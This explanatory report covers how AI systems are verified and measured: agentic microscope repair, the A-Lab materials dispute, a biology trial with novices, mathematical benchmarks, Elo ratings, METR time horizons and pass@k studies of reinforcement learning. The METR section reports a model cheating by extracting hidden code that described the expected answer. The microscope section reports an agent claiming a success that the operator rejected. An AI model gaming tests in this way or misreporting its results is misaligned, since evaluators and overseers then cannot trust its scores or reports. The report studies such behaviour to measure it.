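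Repeating the check helps if the fault is intermittent. A torch with a loose contact might light one time in five without being repaired. If only one attempted repair in ten is right, the false-pass formula implies that 64% of the torches that pass a single check are still faulty. A torch that is still faulty would pass five independent checks only about 3 times in 10,000. But repeating the check can't expose the mistake about the batteries, because that torch now works every time.

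This exercise can be done more cheaply in software. ITBench-AA, one of the benchmarks in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, has 59 incidents based on real events, each with a known cause. In one, seven alerts reported high error rates because people had taken servers offline for maintenance. A model that misses any root cause gets zero for the incident, and the best score in mid-2026 was 46.7%.

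### Faults in a real microscope

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let language models operate a microscope that images individual atoms by scanning a surface with a very fine needle. The needle's tip has to be in good condition, but the operator can't see it directly and must judge it from the images. Operators usually treat a bad tip by pressing it against the surface or applying a voltage pulse, but either can make it worse.

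A human expert first taught the agent the job. The team then damaged a tip, and the agent repaired it on its own in 71 minutes. A measure of how clearly the atoms stood out in the image rose from 20.7 to 295.4, and a human expert confirmed the result. That run used either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, two leading models. Both completed the task at least once without help, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed.

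In a second, harder test, the operator bent a needle and installed it without telling the agent. The agent first reported success, which the operator rejected, and it stopped after trying every procedure it had. It noticed surges of current over smooth parts of the surface and suggested that the tip had a second point, but never worked out that the needle was bent. The operator couldn't get a fully sharp image with that needle either. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't claim that the available measurements could have identified the bend, and a planted fault is a fair test of diagnosis only if the available measurements can identify it.

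Other runs succeeded without a correct diagnosis. When the motor that moves the needle jammed, the agent guessed that the needle had slipped off the crystal. The operator told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, but the next 6,000 steps moved the needle only about 6.5 nanometres. Although the jam had persisted, the agent finished the task. An expert accepted the final image, which was good evidence about the tip but gave no evidence about the motor.

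In another run, the agent gave up after 222 minutes and recommended replacing or reshaping the needle. The operator instead rotated the sample to expose a fresh area, and the agent then succeeded in 29 minutes with one mild treatment of the tip. The needle had probably been nearly ready all along, and the surface was dirty.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can run a correct procedure, get a real measurement and still give an unsupported explanation for it. The experiment itself does not show that the explanation is unsupported.

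### Written questions about laboratory work

Asking a model what went wrong in an experiment is much cheaper than letting it run one. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of expert-written questions about practical laboratory problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, describes the test as measuring knowledge, not the ability to carry out a whole project. The report's results also exclude 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, although judging by eye is a large part of laboratory work.

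Each ProtocolQA question presents a published laboratory procedure with a step deliberately changed or removed, and the model has to choose the correction that would fix the result. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the test has 82 multiple-choice questions. The planted error gives each question a known answer, but the model never has to decide what to measure, and the experiment's outcome is hypothetical.

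Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a cheap test of visual reasoning that used a piece of IKEA furniture. The team laid out and labelled the parts, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. The team had no strong human baseline, but their informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. No model assembled anything, so the test measured how well models match objects to drawings, not whether they can build the furniture.

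The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that tested AI agents on designing, running and analysing experiments. High scores on questions about the field did not reliably translate into laboratory competence.

### Novices with and without a model

A trial can measure whether a model's advice helps a person get a physical result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone on five biology tasks for eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group of 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

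Instruments measured the results, and the staff who assessed them didn't know which group a sample came from. In physical tests, as in written ones, someone has to choose the pass mark, and this blinding protected the trial from bias in that choice. The team lowered one pass mark after the trial, but before the analysts knew who had used a model.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

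The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The other results slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the team also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely helped modestly, but they may not have helped at all.

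Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The trial measured how well beginners used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for experts or later models.

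### Machines that learn from physical results

A model can also direct the equipment itself, though automation alone doesn't test learning. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that replay a fixed procedure from those that use measurements to decide what to do next. One of its examples, LLM-RDF, uses a chemical reaction's measured yield to choose the next conditions. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), an agent changed its plans in response to new results and recovered from failed measurements in three case studies.

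Such systems can improve an experiment without changing the model's weights. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) went further in *π∗0.6*, using reinforcement learning to train a robot model on its own attempts at real tasks, such as folding laundry and making espresso, and on corrections from people who stepped in. The company reports that the method more than doubled how many times the robot could complete some of the hardest tasks in a given time, and roughly halved the failure rate. This is close to the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton called for, though the corrections still depend on human judgement.

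A physical result can be hard to learn from even when the measurement is accurate. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a single reward can't distinguish a badly chosen experiment from a badly executed one. If a robot spills some of the powder for a good recipe, the yield falls, and training makes the system less likely to choose that recipe again. To avoid this, the system has to record what the robot did as well as what it was told to do.

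### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, shows how a correct measurement can lead to a wrong verdict. Its robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. They then X-ray the product, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software looks for the combination of crystal structures that best explains the pattern. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the attempt counts as a success. Otherwise, another program proposes a new recipe.

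Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Just over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of them was new. They re-examined the 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product, including two made with human help, and found problems with 35. Some had more than one:

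| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a version without it was already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

The most common problem is that the calculations can represent only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, like the colours on a chessboard. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random. The database therefore listed many compounds as new that chemists already knew in a disordered form.

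X-rays can sometimes show which form the laboratory made. The predicted, ordered form of one target, Mg₃NiO₄, should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, and it fits a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. For another target, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the two forms have almost identical patterns, so the measurement can't distinguish them.

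Leeman and colleagues argue that the analysis checked only whether the target could explain the pattern. That is not enough if a known material explains it equally well. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that other groups reached similar conclusions about the A-Lab.

In a January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) conceded much of the argument about novelty. They said "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also dropped one compound because it had been in the training data. But after reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. These 36 are not the same set that Leeman and colleagues examined.

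Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues want evidence of the predicted order before anyone claims a new material. The paper's definition doesn't resolve their complaints about poor fits. Despite the correction, the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats the figure of 41 new compounds.

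These errors would have been dangerous if a model had been trained to discover materials with the A-Lab's verdicts as its reward. The model would have been rewarded for a discovery every time it proposed the ordered version of a known, disordered compound, so training could have made such proposals more common.

In some later projects, specialists again made the final interpretation. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), which used the A-Lab for 1,035 samples, human experts reviewed the software's identifications. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) reports that a specialist checked every result from a set of 240 syntheses, including against alternative explanations of the pattern.

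### Cost, delay, noise and safety

Physical checks are slow. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about one every 70 minutes. Egashira and colleagues trained their models on 32,000 sums. At the A-Lab's pace, trying 32,000 recipes once each would take more than four years, and GRPO needs several attempts at each problem. Some laboratories are much faster. One could make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. Tests with people are slower still. Participants in the Hong trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and nine of them completed the core sequence.

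Physical experiments allow few attempts, so it matters how efficiently agents use the equipment's time. *ENPIRE* (2026), which has AI agents run and improve experiments on real robots, therefore measures both how well the robots perform and how well the agents use a limited number of them.

Physical results are also noisier than the output of a program. Claude Opus 5 gave the microscope's needle two voltage pulses of the same strength and length. The first ruined the tip and the second sharpened it. A digital test is easy to repeat from the same starting state, but here the first pulse had already changed the tip. Some experiments also give no usable result. In the later A-Lab project, the system couldn't recover 26 of the 1,035 samples as powder, and the researchers excluded another nine because the X-ray analysis was poor. If the recipes that fail also tend to leave unusable samples, the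 remaining results will overstate how often the recipes work.

Developers can reset a program after a failed test, but a physical mistake can destroy the sample or the instrument, or injure someone, so safety limits restrict what a model can repair. Cheng and colleagues didn't let the agent change the microscope motor's voltage, although raising it is a common way to fix a jam. A low score in such a setup may reflect the restrictions as much as the model's ability.

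### Simulators

A simulator avoids most of these problems by calculating what would happen. A simulated robot can drop thousands of cups in an hour without breaking anything. But if the simulated friction is wrong, the robot may learn a grip that fails on real cups, so Xu and colleagues don't count success in simulation as physical evidence.

The databases behind the A-Lab are a kind of simulator. Several of them now list around 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable. At the A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one lab would need about 80 years to try 100,000 compounds.

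Di Gianluca and colleagues tested 34 such predictions by melting the ingredients together. Only three (9%) produced a new compound in a predicted ordered structure. The 95% interval is about 3% to 23%, and the 34 were not a random sample. Another three formed a predicted structure but were already known, in whole or in part, and ten more formed disordered versions. A definition that ignored novelty and accepted disorder, as the A-Lab's does, would raise the count to as many as 16. Novelty was also hard to check, because the team learned only from a later literature search that other chemists had already made three of its compounds.

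A simulator can make both kinds of verifier error, and one can cause the other. The database the A-Lab used rated LaMnO₃, which chemists have often made, as highly unstable. This probably made a competing compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable when it wasn't. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The failed experiments helped locate a mistake in the calculations, which researchers can correct before choosing more targets.

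The gap between simulation and reality varies widely between families of materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a chemical family that chemists understand well. Another project, on sulfides and selenides, made none of its 15. Researchers therefore need to test a simulator with new experiments before relying on it for a different family of materials, even if it has proved accurate for one.

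## Measuring ability above the human level

An examiner who plants a fault in a torch can grade the repair because they know what is wrong with it. Once models outperform the people who write the tests, there may be nobody who can supply the right answer.

In May 2026, Epoch AI declared the usual design for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that experts can do within several hours and a computer can easily grade. Epoch AI argues that designers now have to give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts outperforming AI.

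This may be partly because short, easily graded tasks are also ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so developers can train models on very similar tasks.

Benchmarks made of longer tasks may also saturate soon. On one test that requires a model to keep track of a large amount of data, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Tasks that are hard to grade require paying people to judge the work. First Proof needed a pool of thirty expert referees for 39 submitted proofs, and it has to repeat the effort for every new system.

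Benchmark designers can still grade automatically without relying on humans who outperform the model. They can set a task that nobody has done, as long as a computer can check or measure the result.

### Unsolved problems with an automatic checker

Any two different selections from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have different totals. In 1931, Paul Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set of whole numbers can be. Doubling repeatedly from 1 always produces such a set, but not always the one with the smallest maximum. For four numbers it gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 8 is larger than 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

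A program can check a proposed set by comparing the totals of all 2ⁿ selections. A benchmark can therefore ask for a set that beats the best known one, even if nobody knows whether such a set exists. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses this format for 50 unsolved problems, and each problem's contributor writes a program to check the answers. Mathematicians also help sort the problems by significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). Epoch AI's benchmarking team says the hardest part is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

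Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list several weaknesses of the format in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Most open problems require a general proof, and no single set of numbers can prove or disprove Erdős's conjecture. Some of the checkers accept strong numerical evidence in place of proof. Others have faults, and in July 2026 Epoch AI dropped two problems because their checkers might miss correct solutions. A checker also can't confirm that no solution exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%.

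Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark requires a formal proof in Lean instead. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems. For each one, a human solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model can pass by proving or disproving a conjecture, so false conjectures are still fair tasks. The comparator tool checks each proof.

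Some of the 68 conjectures are related, so the number a system settles is an imperfect measure of its ability. Three concern the same unknown number, which must be 5, 6 or 7 if it has a definite value, so finding it would settle all three. Seven others concern the same kind of number set, and one new idea could conceivably solve them all.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's solve rate is about 0.4% to 10%.

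Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five conjectures in all:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1, on sets with different totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
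| #548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeated attempts make the comparison with other models more convincing, because a score of two against zero could easily be luck, even between equally good models. GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, so its successes weren't flukes. The other four models failed in all eight of their attempts on these two conjectures, which would happen only once in 256 times if each attempt had a 50% chance of success.

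All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, though some of that money went on solving the same conjectures again. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run itself at roughly $20,000, which seems too low. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices yet, so the test software calculated costs at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572, which puts the run at about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by leaving out #1, which GPT-6 Astra had disproved during the run for $405.

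Solving a conjecture is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may have found a correct argument but reached its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relied on standard results missing from Lean's library. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture depends on a famous open problem, a result mathematicians would value.

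The benchmark's results include failures, which is an advantage over company announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI's successes in mathematics "are announced and failures are not."

### How open problems run out

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. Future models may train on these solutions, so Epoch AI proposes comparing models only on conjectures that were still open at the newest model's training cut-off.

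That would leave 51 conjectures if nobody solved any more before the cut-off. GPT-6 Astra's five successes would drop out, and every existing model's score would fall to zero, including Astra's 3%. The reduced test could show that a new model had surpassed the old ones, but it couldn't rank the old ones.

A problem can also be open just because few people have looked at it. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and had solutions that were simple variations on well-known techniques. He tried to exclude such problems, but some of the 68 may still have surprisingly easy solutions. Experts also need time to judge how much of a solution is new. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of #74 used only three different arguments.

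A test without a known solution can also saturate at once. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network without deliberately including a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Only time and cost therefore distinguish the two newer models on this test.

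### Scores with no known ceiling

Erdős's question also works as an optimisation task. A program can score a set of n numbers by dividing the largest by 2ⁿ, and lower scores are better. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, score 0.5, while the set 3, 5, 6, 7 scores 7/16, or about 0.44. Before GPT-6 Astra's disproof, the best known construction scored about 0.22 for large sets. With this scoring, a model can set a record without settling the conjecture.

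Epoch AI recommends three benchmarks of this kind. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs. ALE-Bench, on which RiVER's developers tested their models, tests how well models write programs that find good solutions under constraints. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can post-train another model. Epoch AI argues that such a benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models match the human baseline. It sees no reason to stop at 51.1% on PostTrainBench, which is apparently the human level.

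A score for one task is easy to interpret. If a program runs four times as fast, its users wait a quarter as long. A score for a whole benchmark is harder to interpret because it depends on how the designers combine the tasks. Suppose two programs each take an hour. Model A makes the first 100 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, while model B makes both four times as fast. A's average speed-up is 50.5 and B's is 4, but running both programs takes about 61 minutes with A's versions and 30 minutes with B's.

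Comparisons between models also require equal computing budgets. A model that can try a thousand programs will usually find a better one than a model that can try ten, so its higher score may reflect the extra computing.

A task with no known ceiling may still have a limit. For a set of four numbers, an exhaustive search shows that the largest number can't be less than 7, so that task is finished. Likewise, if a program takes 100 seconds and any version of it needs at least 10 seconds to read its data, the greatest possible speed-up is tenfold. After a ninefold speed-up, only about one second is left to save, and small variations in timing may hide the differences between models that get this far.

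Mathematics can sometimes show how much room for improvement is left. If a delivery route is 1,030 kilometres long and someone has proved that no route can be shorter than 1,000, a better model can shorten it by at most 3%. Without such a bound, similar top scores are hard to interpret, as in forecasting, where nobody knows the best possible Brier score.

Published solutions also weaken these benchmarks. Changing the inputs prevents a model from memorising outputs, but once a faster algorithm is public, a model can learn the algorithm itself. Its score is then weaker evidence that it could have discovered the algorithm, though the faster program is just as useful.

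Epoch AI expects that optimisation benchmarks will always be relevant in some sense, because there will always be resources to use more efficiently. This is plausible for optimisation in general, but any fixed list of tasks can run out of measurable improvements. PostTrainBench also has a limit, because its score is a percentage.

### Contests between models

A contest doesn't need an answer key or a known best score, because each model only has to beat its opponents. In CodeClash, models write programs that compete against each other. Epoch AI suggests long series of card games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, which would show whether a model can get good at a game by playing it repeatedly, as people do. Forecasting tournaments also rank entrants against one another, although real events decide the scores.

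Chess organisers usually turn wins and losses into Elo ratings, and the same method works for models. If A's rating is D points higher than B's, the formula predicts that A will win a share of the games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 200 to 76%.

Only the difference between ratings matters, so a model's rating can change when the pool changes. Suppose a pool contains two models rated 1,600 and 1,400, and the organisers keep the average at 1,500. A newcomer then beats the stronger model 76% of the time, which puts it 200 points ahead. The three ratings become 1,700, 1,500 and 1,300. The former leader has lost 100 points although it plays as well as before.

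Organisers can solve this by keeping an old model in the pool and fixing its rating. This works as long as the old model sometimes wins. A newcomer that wins 99 games out of 100 is about 800 points ahead, but if it wins all 100, the results put no upper limit on its lead. The organisers then need opponents of intermediate strength to measure the lead.

It takes many games to tell which of two closely matched models is better. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% at the usual significance threshold takes about 2,400 games. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair this closely would take about 108,000 games. That may need little compute if finished programs play each other automatically, but it needs a lot if a model has to reason through each game or write a new program for it.

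A single rating can also hide how a model does against particular opponents. Model A may usually beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, as in rock–paper–scissors. Each model's rating then depends on how often it met each opponent. Developers may train a model to exploit the weaknesses of current rivals, which raises its rating without making it much better at the game.

A contest stops measuring ability when the game no longer gives better players an advantage. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so their results can't show which would be better at a harder game. Contests in a richer game can stay informative for much longer, but winning them doesn't prove that a model has passed the human level. Proving that requires games against strong people, or against programs whose strength relative to people is already known.

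### Why human working time fails at the top

The research organisation METR uses human working time as a common scale for the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the expert's time, and models usually work several times faster than people.

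METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of h is reliable when the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of it.

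Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model solves 90% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on β. The formula gives 87 hours if β is 1.3, 144 hours if it is 1, and 369 hours if it is 0.7. Without longer tasks, METR can't tell which is closest. In May 2026, it warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

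The evidence for human times is also weakest for the longest tasks. In the suite METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

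Cheating made the next problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
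|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and may also bias the result because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise do.

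Even where METR has enough tasks, equal proportional increases in human time aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of time horizons may therefore not reflect steady progress in ability.

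GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating a different suite, which contains tasks for models to do without writing out their reasoning, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

We can't measure how long people take to do work that nobody has done. GPT-6 Astra's faster disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture took 27 hours, but we don't know how long a person would have needed. Some work that people have done is almost as hard to time. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski guesses that one task that models have completed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks, but he calls the guess extremely speculative.

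Very long projects also rarely consist of one continuous task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could work on them at once. AI Productivity reports that Cotra expects the idea of a time horizon to start breaking down at around 100 hours. A month of work for one engineer may be a few days' work for a team, and many copies of a model can work in parallel.

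Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should extend the range in which METR can make reliable estimates, but collecting human times for them is expensive. Timing three experts on a single month-long (160-hour) task takes 480 hours of skilled work, and an expert who gives up doesn't provide a completion time.

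## Whether training against verifiers adds new ability

A model trained against a verifier usually solves more problems on its first attempt than it did before. Researchers disagree about what has changed. Some think training mostly makes the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally, which is often called sharpening. Others think training also leads the model to solutions that the starting model couldn't reach. If training only sharpens, the starting model's abilities limit how much it can improve, even with a perfect verifier.

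### Counting attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows how many problems the model can solve given many attempts.

Suppose training changes a model's success rates on ten problems as follows:

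| Problems | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 1% | 5% |
| Two | 1% | 0.001% |
| One | 0% | 0% |

The formula then gives these scores:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.4% | 48.5% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| After training | 41.0% | 58.0% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

First-attempt accuracy has almost quadrupled, but the model now rarely uses an approach that previously solved two of the problems in 1% of attempts. If the success rate on those two had stayed at 1%, pass@1000 would have stayed at 90%. GRPO does little to preserve such rare successes, because when a problem is solved in only 1% of attempts, most groups of answers contain no correct one.

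Measuring pass@k with only k attempts gives noisy results. Researchers therefore collect a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct answers out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%.

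### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made an influential case that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as attempts increased, often within a few hundred.

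The table shows one run, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems (%) | pass@1, new problems (%) | pass@256, new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 very little. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

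Other figures in the paper show less narrowing. In a comparison of six training methods, three produced models that matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 on the new problems. All six raised pass@256 slightly on MATH-500. The paper's evidence that training failed to widen the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than its evidence that training always narrows it.

The trained models also solved nearly the same problems as the originals. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all of them.

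Yue and colleagues suggest that language makes exploration hard. Game-playing systems can start from random moves, but random text almost never solves a problem. A language model has to search close to what pre-training taught it to write, because answers far from that usually fail and earn no reward.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k can overstate the original model's reasoning ability, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a program that guessed at random would, on average, get the right answer at least once on 64% of them.

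*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It reports that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning inflate pass@k. But another language model has to judge the reasoning, and even if it rarely accepts flawed reasoning, one such error in hundreds of attempts can make a problem look solved.

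Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions by hand. From GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they picked those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to conclude much from about hard problems.

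Even reading the solutions is error-prone. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel when it subtracts. The method is sound, so the example still shows that the model could find a valid approach to the problem.

Guessing can't explain everything, because the curves also cross in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

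### Problems the starting model never solved

A model's pass@k can fall even when training has taught it to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoids this by testing a trained model only on problems that its starting model failed.

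They began with 53,682 competition problems and removed those that are hard to grade automatically. From the rest, they sampled problems that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times in a row. They kept a problem only if one of two stronger OpenAI models could reproduce the recorded answer, which removed many faulty answer keys. Then 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters made 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. At least one model failed on 181 of the problems, and all 11 starting models failed on 41.

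| Trained model | Training method | Problems the starting model missed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Prolonged reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | The same, for longer | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning with more exploration | 99 | 21 (21%) |
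| Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model | 112 | 66 (59%) |
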